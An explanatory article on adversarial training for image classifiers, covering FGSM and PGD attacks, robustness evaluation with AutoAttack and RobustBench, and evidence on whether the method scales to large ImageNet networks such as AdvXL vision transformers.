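# Adversarial training of deep neural networks: whether it scales and how far its protection reaches

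## Adversarial training and the two questions about it

Adversarial training makes a neural network more resistant to inputs that someone has altered to fool it. During training, an attack program searches for small changes to each example that would make the network get it wrong, and the network then trains on the changed examples with their correct labels. Most of the research concerns image classification, where the changes can be too faint for a person to notice. Stronger attacks have broken most other proposed defences, while adversarial training has held up better. Researchers still disagree about whether large networks can be trained this way with a reasonable amount of computation, and about how far from the training data the protection reaches.

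### Images, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes the numbers that make up a picture and returns a score for each possible class, such as cat or truck. It predicts the class with the highest score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 150,528 inputs in total. Engineers usually rescale these from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1, which is why papers in this field express changes to images as fractions of 255. A neural network computes the scores in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function.

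A convolutional network is a neural network whose layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter applies the same few weights at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner responds to such an edge anywhere in the image. Much of the work on robustness uses the ResNet, a family of convolutional networks, and its wider version, the WideResNet.

The loss measures how wrong the network is on one labelled image. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is close to 0 when that probability is near 100%, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%.

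The gradient of the loss gives, for each adjustable number, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Ordinary training repeatedly computes the gradient with respect to the weights and moves them a small step in the opposite direction. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to make the network's answer worse.

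Most of the evidence comes from two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, which Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* splits into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet, in its standard form, has about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks commonly take 224 by 224 crops of them as input. Each crop contains 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, and ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images, so one pass over it processes well over a thousand times as much data. A training method that is slow but usable on CIFAR-10 can therefore be impractical on ImageNet.

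### Why a tiny change can be enough

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign it to a chosen wrong class, and they succeeded on every sample they tried. In one set of pictures, the altered images look unchanged to the eye, but the network labels all of them "ostrich". Random noise was far less effective. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

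Simple arithmetic shows how aim can matter so much. Take a linear classifier for 224 by 224 colour images: it multiplies each of the 150,528 inputs by a weight and adds up the products, and a positive total means "cat". Let every weight be either +0.001 or −0.001, and let an attacker change each input by at most 4/255, which is 1.6% of the range from darkest to brightest. If the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one, all the small effects point the same way, and the score falls by

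150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 2.4.

Suppose the score was 1.2, which a standard logistic classifier reads as a 77% probability of "cat". After the change it is about −1.2 and the probability is 24%. Now let the attacker choose the signs at random. Most of the effects cancel, and the typical movement grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 0.006.

With the same budget, the effect is about 390 times smaller. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, the ratio is about 55, so higher resolution helps the attacker.

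Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n inputs, weights of average size m and a change of at most ε per input, an aimed change can move the score by εmn. They also proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave in a largely linear way, but this proposal has held up less well. Many deep networks consist of linear pieces joined at bends, and measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that images and their attacked versions lay on different pieces, with more bends along the attack direction than along random ones. The linear example still shows that many imperceptible changes can add up to a large one, but it poorly describes what a deep network does between the original image and the attacked one.

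### From one gradient step to a training method

Any attack needs a threat model, which is a rule about what the attacker may do. For images, the threat model usually limits the size of the change. The most common limit uses the ℓ∞ norm, which means that no input value may change by more than a perturbation budget ε. The usual budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

The linear argument led Goodfellow and colleagues straight to an attack, the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Write x for the image, y for its correct label, θ for the weights and L for the loss. The attacked image is

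x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only its direction, +1 or −1, for each pixel. Every pixel therefore moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the best possible attack on a linear classifier, but it may not be the best on a deep network, because the gradient describes the loss only close to x.

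Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small network, which cut its error on ordinary digits from 1.6% to below 1.2%, but finding each example took a slow optimisation. FGSM is faster because it needs only one gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a loss that weighted the clean image and its FGSM version equally, recomputing the FGSM version against the current weights. On handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25, this cut the error on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size, as a control, left the error at 86% to 90%, much as the linear example would suggest. When the adversarially trained network did misclassify an attacked image, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

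The form of the method that most later work builds on comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They replaced the single step with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which takes several smaller steps and looks at the gradient again after each one:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ].

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any value that has strayed outside the budget back to the nearest allowed one. They also wrote down what the whole procedure is trying to achieve:

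minimise over θ the average, over labelled images (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

S is the set of changes that the threat model allows. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the change δ in S that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no allowed change to that image can fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses. In practice, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD is used to approximate it.

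With the CIFAR-10 settings of Mądry and colleagues (a budget of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255), each training iteration starts with a batch of labelled images. The program gives every pixel value a random nudge within the budget, runs the batch through the network, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It then moves each pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss. Suppose the random nudge takes a value from 120 to 123 on the 0–255 scale. If the gradient stays positive, the next steps take it to 125, 127 and 129, and the projection cuts 129 back to 128, the highest value the budget permits. After seven rounds, the program runs the finished images through the network with their original labels, computes the gradient with respect to the weights, and updates them. It then discards the attacked images, because attacks must be recomputed for the new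 weights. The argument over how much compute adversarial training needs starts with these extra passes. With the ten-step attack now common on CIFAR-10, an iteration takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

Training on attacked images does not obviously lower the worst-case loss, because each step measures the loss at only one attacked version of each image. By Danskin's theorem, a step that uses the gradient at the exact worst point does lower the worst-case loss if the function is smooth. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD only approximates the worst point, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments. The loss on attacked images fell steadily during training, and when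 they restarted PGD 100,000 times around a single image, the attacks ended at many different places with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that uses only gradients.

Two of their other findings bear on the dispute over how much computation adversarial training needs. Networks they trained on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget learned to handle FGSM but had no resistance to PGD, so FGSM was not a safe substitute, even though it takes less computation. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image. Robust classification seems to need a bigger network than ordinary classification does, and a bigger network increases the computation in each of those extra passes.

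### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but an attack can also miss one that exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and weaker attacks tend to give higher figures. One CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its measured robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

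For some defences, the test was much more misleading. If a network's gradients don't lead towards adversarial examples, a gradient attack stalls even when such examples lie close by. This is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of nine defences from a single conference relied on a form of it.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) explain a simple way that masking can arise. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 1,000 doesn't change their ranking, so the network makes the same decisions and is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the probability of the correct class is now so close to 1 that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. One network they tested had 89.48% accuracy under an attack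 on the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% under an attack on a loss that ignores the scale of the scores.

Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to choose. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other the scale-free loss. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the decision. Square Attack makes random changes and uses no gradients, so masking cannot stop it in the same way. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 published networks and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group had released lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, which is decent support for the conjecture about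 PGD, at least for that network.

The same group built a public leaderboard, *RobustBench*, on the test. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues fix the datasets and budgets, rerun AutoAttack themselves and exclude defences that the attacks cannot test fairly, such as networks that answer at random or have zero gradients. AutoAttack and RobustBench became the standard because they let researchers compare defences on equal terms. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable test. But an AutoAttack score is only an upper bound on a defence's robustness. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues lowered it to 7.40% just by restarting Square Attack more often. The maintainers of RobustBench therefore also invite adaptive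 attacks, which are designed against one particular defence.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 networks for CIFAR-10 and 30 for ImageNet on the leaderboard under the ℓ∞ limit as of July 2026, the newest of them from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet, has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. The most robust ImageNet network, a transformer rather than a convolutional network, has 78.80% and 62.12%, under a limit half as large. Bunzel compares these clean accuracies with those of the best networks without adversarial training, which reach 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 91.00% on ImageNet. The most robust networks are therefore about 6 and 12 points less accurate on ordinary images, though some of that gap comes from differences in network design.

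A perfect score may be impossible. The budgets are meant to be too small to change what a picture shows, but Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that around a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images AutoAttack produced against their best network no longer fit their original label, even to a human viewer.

### Four meanings of "outside the training distribution"

RobustBench's main ranking tests each network on the dataset it trained on, against the kind of attack it trained on. It doesn't measure how the network performs under other conditions. Much of the apparent disagreement about those conditions comes from people using "outside the training distribution" for four different situations.

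The mildest case is a valid input that resembles few training images. A ship photographed from directly above is an example, and such a picture could appear in the test set. A network may classify it correctly and still be easy to attack there. Regions where this happens are blind spots in the narrow sense. Szegedy and colleagues used the term more broadly, for any weakness that adversarial examples expose.

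Dataset shift is a change in the source of the images or the conditions under which they were taken, while the classes stay the same. Croce and colleagues use three shifted test sets for CIFAR-10 networks: CIFAR-10-C, which adds corruptions such as fog; CIFAR-10.1, a new sample of similar pictures; and CINIC-10, which draws on a different source. Each set can be used to measure plain accuracy, with no attacker, and robust accuracy, with an attacker altering the shifted images, and a network can do well on one measure but badly on the other.

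Under threat shift, the attack differs in kind or size from the one used in training, while the images remain familiar. For example, a network trained with ℓ∞ changes might face changes limited in the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Neither limit covers every change the other allows, so training against one leaves some of the other's changes unseen. On a CIFAR-10 image, an attack that moves every value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. An attacker held to that ℓ2 limit can change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ limit allows.

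Finally, an input may belong to none of the classes the network was trained on. If a CIFAR-10 network is given an image of a house number or a patch of woven cloth, all ten of its possible answers are wrong, so neither clean nor robust accuracy is meaningful. It is more useful to measure whether the network's confidence is low enough for a user to set the input aside, and whether an attacker can raise that confidence with a small change to the input.

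### The two questions and the four positions

The dispute over scaling is about whether adversarial training is practical for large image networks, especially convolutional ones. One side argues that better training recipes and attacks that need less computation have already made it practical. The other replies that useful robustness still requires too much computation and data, and sacrifices too much accuracy on clean images, for most uses.

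Researchers disagree about whether the protection from adversarial training holds for inputs unlike those in training. Some think it ends close to the training examples, which leaves valid inputs that the training data barely covers open to attack. Others think adversarial training changes what a network responds to, so that some of the protection carries over to altered images and to attacks not used in training.

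## The case that large networks can be trained adversarially at reasonable cost

Researchers who expect adversarial training to scale treat the extra computation it requires as an engineering problem. They think much of that computation adds little, because a network can do most of its learning from weaker attacks and smaller images than the standard method uses. In their view, engineers can use the saved computation to train larger networks on more images, and robust accuracy then rises with scale, much as clean accuracy does in ordinary training. ImageNet is the main test of this view.

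### Counting the passes

An ordinary training update takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Each attack step adds another forward and backward pass, so an update with a K-step attack takes about K + 1 times as much computation as an ordinary one.

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) puts the overhead of adversarial training at 3 to 30 times. The range comes almost entirely from the number of attack steps, so an overhead figure means little without it. Training takes 3 times as many passes through the network as standard training with two attack steps, 8 times as many with seven, and 31 times as many with thirty. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives 5 to 10 times as typical, which fits attacks of roughly four to nine steps.

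Adversarial training takes somewhat less time in practice than the count implies. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues list 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 minutes with a seven-step attack, a ratio of 6.9 rather than 8. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, found that training with a one-step attack took only about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training, rather than twice as long. This is probably partly because an attack step can skip the gradient for the weights. The attack also doesn't repeat the work of loading and preparing images.

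### The ImageNet starting point: 128 GPUs

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, found that image changes too faint to see cause strong, scattered responses deeper in the network. They added four blocks to a ResNet to smooth these responses. The best version did this by averaging each position with others that resemble it. They trained the whole network adversarially on ImageNet using thirty attack steps, and later work set out to reduce the computation this required.

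To make this feasible, they split each batch of 4,096 images across 128 Nvidia V100 graphics processors (GPUs). Training lasted 110 epochs, or passes through the whole training set. Without the extra blocks, the 101-layer ResNet-101 took about 38 hours and the 152-layer ResNet-152 about 52 hours, or roughly 4,900 and 6,700 GPU-hours. Neither network is especially large by current standards.

The threat model was also unusual, with a budget of 16/255, four times today's usual limit. But the attacks were targeted, meaning the attacker had to make the network predict one particular wrong class, picked at random, which is harder than causing any mistake. Because of these two differences, the results can't be compared with the usual ones at 4/255. Under a ten-step attack, the ResNet-152 with smoothing blocks had 55.7% robust accuracy, against 27.9% for the previous best. Under a 2,000-step attack,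 it still had 42.6%.

The smoothing blocks accounted for only 3.2 points of that improvement, since the same ResNet-152 without them reached 52.5% under the ten-step attack. Most of the advantage over the earlier work seems to have come from running plain adversarial training well on a lot of hardware, though the two systems also differed in other ways, including the type of network. The result encouraged the optimists because it showed that the standard method worked on ImageNet, but the amount of computing it required still had to be reduced.

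### "Free" adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues started from a wasted opportunity in the standard method. When a backward pass computes the gradient for the weights, it works its way from the loss back through every layer. Extending it by one more stage, to the pixels, costs almost nothing. A single backward pass can therefore provide both the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the attack. Their algorithm keeps a current change δ for each image in the batch and works as follows:

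1. Add δ to the images, run one forward pass and one backward pass, and keep both gradients.
2. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
3. Update the attack with the pixel gradient g: δ becomes δ + ε · sign(g), cut back to the range from −ε to +ε.
4. Repeat with the same batch until it has had m turns, then move to the next batch and use the last δ as its starting point.

Step 4 repeats each batch because one backward pass gives only one attack step, which on its own is a very weak attack. With m repeats, the changes to each image build up over several steps, as they do in PGD. Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of updates the same. A schedule of 100 epochs with m = 4 becomes 25 epochs in which every batch appears four times in a row, so the total compute stays close to that of ordinary training.

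The shortcut changes the attack in two ways. It computes the pixel gradient with the weights from before the update, so each attack step is slightly out of date when the network trains on it. Its step size is the full budget, so a pixel value that starts unchanged can only be shifted by −ε, 0 or +ε, whereas PGD's smaller steps can stop in between. Repeating batches also means that the network goes through the dataset fewer times, and clean accuracy falls as m grows.

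With m = 8, a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 in 785 minutes, five more than ordinary training took. It reached 86.0% clean accuracy and 46.8% robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD at the usual budget of 8/255. The seven-step PGD network of Mądry and colleagues had similar accuracy (87.3% and 45.8%) but took about seven times as long to train.

The best-known run was on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 trained in about two days on a single workstation with four P100 GPUs. The perturbation budget was 2/255, half of what later became standard. The best setting, m = 4, gave 64.4% clean accuracy and 43.4% robust accuracy under 100-step PGD. An ordinary ResNet-50 had 76.0% clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy.

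At 4/255 the free method's advantage is less clear. It gave 60.2% clean and 31.8% robust accuracy in 3,016 minutes. Training with two PGD steps gave 64.1% and 36.3% in 10,435 minutes, about four points better on both measures for 3.5 times the training time. Shafahi and colleagues then used some of the saved time to train a larger network. A ResNet-152 trained with the free method reached 64.4% and 36.0%, nearly the same as the two-step ResNet-50. It took about 2.4 times as long as the free ResNet-50, or roughly 7,200 minutes, which is about 70% of the two-step run. The larger network takes more compute each time it is used, but the result illustrates the scaling argument that a large network trained with an attack that needs less compute can match a smaller network trained with a more intensive one.

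### Normalisation

Some changes to the network itself raise robustness without noticeably slowing training. One of these changes is to batch normalisation, a standard component of convolutional networks. During training, batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network using their mean and variance over the current batch of images. At test time there may be no batch, so it uses averages stored during training.

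Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, showed that mixing clean and attacked images in a batch, as in the original recipe of Goodfellow and colleagues, greatly reduces robustness. They trained ResNet-152s on ImageNet with the settings of the 128-GPU run (thirty-step targeted attacks with perturbations of up to 16/255) and tested them with a 2,000-step attack. Training on equal numbers of clean and attacked images gave 20.9% robust accuracy, while training on attacked images alone gave 39.2%.

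Their explanation is that clean and attacked images produce such different signals inside the network that a shared mean and variance suits neither. To test this, they kept the clean images in training but gave each kind of image its own normalisation statistics, while sharing all the convolutional filters. With the statistics for attacked images, robust accuracy was 38.3%, almost as high as when training without any clean images. With the statistics for clean images, the same filters gave 79.3% clean accuracy, slightly above the 78.9% of an ordinary ResNet-152. The demonstration is neat, but it isn't a finished defence because a user can't know whether an incoming image is an attack, and therefore which statistics to use.

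Group normalisation avoids the choice because it computes its statistics from each image separately. Training on the mixture with group normalisation gave 39.0% robust and 67.5% clean accuracy. Clean accuracy was 5.2 points higher than with batch normalisation trained only on attacked images, and robust accuracy was practically unchanged. In a simpler fix, Xie and Yuille made batch normalisation use its stored averages for the last ten epochs of training, as it does at test time, and robust accuracy rose by 3.0 points.

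Normalisation also affects how strong the training attack has to be. When Xie and Yuille trained only on attacked images, cutting the attack from thirty steps to five reduced the passes per update from 31 to 6 and lowered robust accuracy by 3.3 points. With mixed batches and ordinary batch normalisation, the same cut left almost no robustness. Someone who had tried only the mixed recipe would wrongly conclude that adversarial training on ImageNet always needs thirty-step attacks.

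It is less clear how much of this applies to today's settings. Xie and Yuille report that the mixing problem disappeared when perturbations were limited to 8/255, and others had trained successfully on mixed batches with small datasets. The problem may matter little at 4/255, which is now the usual limit.

### Depth

Adversarial training seems to benefit more from extra layers than ordinary training does, though the layers require more computation. In Xie and Yuille's experiments, going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points under adversarial training, but raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points under ordinary training. Ordinary training stopped benefiting at around 200 layers, while the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was still rising at 638. Its clean accuracy also rose, from about 62.6% to 68.7%. Xie and Yuille concluded that networks considered deep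 for ordinary classification are still too shallow for adversarial training, which is consistent with the earlier finding of Mądry and colleagues that small networks sometimes fail at it completely.

### Smooth activations

The large gain on ImageNet that took the least extra compute came from replacing the ReLU, the function most convolutional networks use between their layers. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Ordinary training works well enough despite this jump, but adversarial training depends on gradients both to find the attack and to update the weights.

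In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie and colleagues tested smoother gradients separately in the attack and in the weight updates. Their baseline, a ResNet-50 trained for 100 epochs with a one-step attack at 4/255, had 68.8% clean accuracy and 33.0% robust accuracy under 200-step PGD. They then kept the ReLU in the forward pass but computed gradients as if it were a smooth curve. Robust accuracy rose to 34.5% when they did this only for the attack, 35.8% when they did it only for the weight updates, and 36.9% when they did it for both.

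They then replaced the ReLU altogether. The best replacement was the SiLU, which multiplies its input by a sigmoid, a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. With it, the ResNet-50's robust accuracy rose from 33.0% to 42.3%, and its clean accuracy rose slightly to 69.7%. Extra computation did not produce a similar gain with the ReLU. A second attack step added 0.6 points of robust accuracy, and doubling the training time reduced robust accuracy by 1.8 points while improving clean accuracy.

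A separate experiment suggests that smoothness itself is responsible. The ELU is an activation function with an adjustable setting, and it is smooth only when the setting is 1. The network's robust accuracy was 41.1% at that setting but fell to 33.2%, about the same as with the ReLU, at a setting of 2, where the ELU's slope jumps. A version that stays smooth at every setting never lost more than half a point.

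Xie and colleagues tested on ImageNet with PGD rather than AutoAttack, so their figures may slightly overstate robustness. However, their checks are evidence against gradient masking. Robust accuracy levelled off as the attack got longer (42.7% after 50 steps, 42.3% after 200) and fell to zero when they raised the perturbation budget to 16/255, as it should if the attack is working.

The evidence is weaker on CIFAR-10. Xie and colleagues found that some smooth functions helped there, by up to 2.3 points under AutoAttack, but the SiLU made results significantly worse. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) ranks the SiLU best on CIFAR-10, but reports no consistent advantage for smooth functions and describes the ReLU as still a good choice. It is safer to treat the gain as an ImageNet result and test it again in any other setting.

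Xie and colleagues then scaled up the SiLU network. Tripling its depth added 3.7 points of robust accuracy, and quadrupling its width added 2.8. Using larger input images added up to 1.8 points, even though more pixels give an attacker more small changes to add up. The network also trained on attacks at the larger size, and the extra detail apparently helped it more than it helped the attacker. Making all three changes together gave 78.2% clean and 51.2% robust accuracy.

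Xie and colleagues got their best result with EfficientNet-L1, a large convolutional network, which reached 82.2% clean and 58.6% robust accuracy. The same network had 84.1% clean accuracy without adversarial training, so adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy by 1.9 points, compared with 7.1 points for the ResNet-50. Optimists rely heavily on this comparison because it suggests that the usual loss of clean accuracy is partly due to networks being too small. The comparison depends on one-step training, which can fail suddenly in other settings, and Xie and colleagues stopped training early to avoid such a failure.

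### AdvXL: weak attacks on small images first

Until 2024, hardly anyone had tried adversarial training on datasets much larger than ImageNet. That year, Wang, Li and colleagues used a method they call AdvXL to train networks of up to a billion weights on more than a billion images (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*).

Most of their networks are vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and updates each token using all the others at each layer. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of tokens. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 tokens and a 112 by 112 pixel image gives 49, so halving the image's width and height cuts the computation by about three quarters.

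AdvXL trains a network in two stages. By default, the long first stage uses 112-pixel images and a one-step attack, for the equivalent of 200 epochs of ImageNet. The short second stage uses 224-pixel images and a three-step attack. Each image in the second stage takes far more computation, but there are so few of them that the total stays manageable.

Wang and colleagues checked each of these choices on ViT-B/16, a fairly small model, trained on ImageNet alone. ("B" stands for base, the number is the patch width, and the larger models are L, H and g.) With full-size images throughout training, the model had 75.5% clean accuracy and 54.5% robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD at 4/255. Shrinking the images to 112 pixels in the long stage cut that stage's computation to a quarter and gave 73.0% clean and 52.5% robust accuracy. Shrinking them further to 96 pixels lowered robust accuracy by another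 2.6 points. Hiding three quarters of the patches at random saved as much computation as shrinking the images to 112 pixels, but robust accuracy was lower, at 46.5%.

The strength of the attack in the long stage made almost no difference. One, two and three steps gave 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% robust accuracy, although three steps took twice as much computation as one. Attack strength mattered more in the short stage, where one step gave 50.6% and three gave 52.5%. Leaving out the short stage did by far the most harm, lowering robust accuracy by 13.2 points to 39.3%. Spending the same computation on extending the long stage instead recovered much less of that loss. These results are good evidence that networks can learn most of what they need from weak attacks, provided that they finish training on strong ones.

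Web images have captions but no class labels, so Wang and colleagues used CLIP, which normally trains an image encoder and a text encoder together to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. They kept a pretrained text encoder fixed and trained the image encoder. The attack alters a picture so that it fits its own caption less well than the other captions in the batch, and the image encoder learns to match it correctly anyway.

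The table shows the results of Wang and colleagues' experiments with increasing model size, image variety and training length. Samples are images processed in the long stage, counting repeats, and compute is in units of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. All the runs also trained on ImageNet itself and finished with 38.4 million full-size samples. The two largest datasets, LAION-400M and DataComp-1B, contain captioned images from the web.

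| Model | Extra training images | Samples | Compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
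| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M (400 million) | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

A bigger model adds little robustness without more data. On ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the compute but raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points. Training ViT-L on more varied images raised it by 1.4 points with no extra compute. The ViT-L trained on LAION-400M also beat the larger ViT-H trained on ImageNet-21K by 1.7 points at nearly the same compute.

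Wang and colleagues saw no sign of saturation by the last row. From the first row to the last, compute grew about 77-fold and robust accuracy rose by 15.7 points, an average of 2.5 points for each doubling of compute. That is arguably a lot of compute for the gain in robustness, but clean accuracy also rose by more than ten points over the same range.

Wang and colleagues trained their largest model, a ViT-g/14 with about a billion weights, on DataComp-1B. They shrank its training images even further in the long stage, to 84 pixels, used two attack steps in that stage, and added a brief final stage at 336 pixels. The model has 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 78.9% and 59.6% for the Swin-L transformer, the previous best in their comparison.

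The ViT-g is also more robust than earlier networks to types of attack that were not used in its training. With changes limited to an ℓ2 length of 2, its robust accuracy is 70.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. Under the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute sizes of all the changes, its robust accuracy is 46.7% at a limit of 75, up from 33.8%.

The AdvXL run took about 12 times the compute of the Swin-L, according to the published figures. Wang and colleagues estimate that the same training without small images and weak attacks would have taken about 250 times the Swin-L's compute. Their preprint, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), gave these ratios as 15 and over 300, and those numbers still circulate. The ratios fell because the published version raised the estimate for the Swin-L from 4.0 to 5.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, while the AdvXL run stayed the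 same.

Whether 12 times is reasonable depends on the budget. Wang and colleagues mention that training on billion-image datasets takes on the order of thousands of GPU-days or TPU-days (TPUs are Google's AI processors). By comparison, the 128-GPU run for ResNet-152 took about 280 GPU-days, and free adversarial training of ResNet-50 took about eight. With AdvXL, a well-funded laboratory can do adversarial training at very large scale, but it is still expensive for a university group.

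### Where this leaves convolutional networks

The record-setting AdvXL models are transformers, so their results don't show whether large convolutional networks scale equally well. Wang and colleagues compared vision transformers (ViTs) with ConvNeXt, a convolutional design that borrows several ideas from transformers. When trained on ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B had 54.2% robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD, compared with 52.5% for ViT-B/16. With LAION-400M added and larger versions of both, ViT-L/16 did better, at 62.2% compared with 58.5% for ConvNeXt-L. Clean accuracy followed the same pattern.

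The convolutional network gained 4.3 points from scale, but the transformer gained more than twice as much. The RobustBench leaders, a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and a transformer on ImageNet, fit the same pattern. A plausible reason is that convolutional networks use the same filters at every position, which helps when images are scarce but matters less when there are hundreds of millions.

Two pairs of networks are weak evidence for a general rule, though, and the recipe may favour the ViT. Shrinking the input suits a network whose computation depends on the number of patches. The Swin transformer, which repeatedly reduces the resolution inside the network, could not train properly on 112-pixel images without design changes, because its last stage had only a 3 by 3 grid. ConvNeXt reduces the resolution similarly. Nobody seems to have published a comparison at this scale with a recipe built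 for convolutional networks.

Convolutional networks nearly match transformers at the scale that more groups are able to train. In the AutoAttack comparison that Wang and colleagues compiled, ConvNeXt-L has 58.5% robust accuracy and Swin-L has 59.6%, for the same compute. Another ConvNeXt-L, with a modified first layer, has 59.4% on slightly enlarged images. It started from the weights of an ordinary trained network and needed only about a third as much adversarial training, not counting the earlier ordinary training. This may be the most practical route for anyone who already has a good ordinary network or can download one.

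Robust networks can also serve as starting points for other models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that of the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet networks on RobustBench in February 2025, seven were ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L, smaller versions of them, or models built on their trained weights. The paper uses ImageNet networks trained with a three-step attack at 4/255. Measured in passes, this takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training, down from thirty-one times in 2018.

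### The ImageNet record and the move to image-text models

AdvXL's 71.0% still appears to be the highest published robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 under AutoAttack. The RobustBench leaderboard understates what large-scale training has achieved, because its top ImageNet entry as of July 2026 has 62.12%, about nine points less. It seems never to have included AdvXL, since the highest clean accuracy among the 30 networks that Bunzel took from it is about 81.5%, and AdvXL's is 83.9%.

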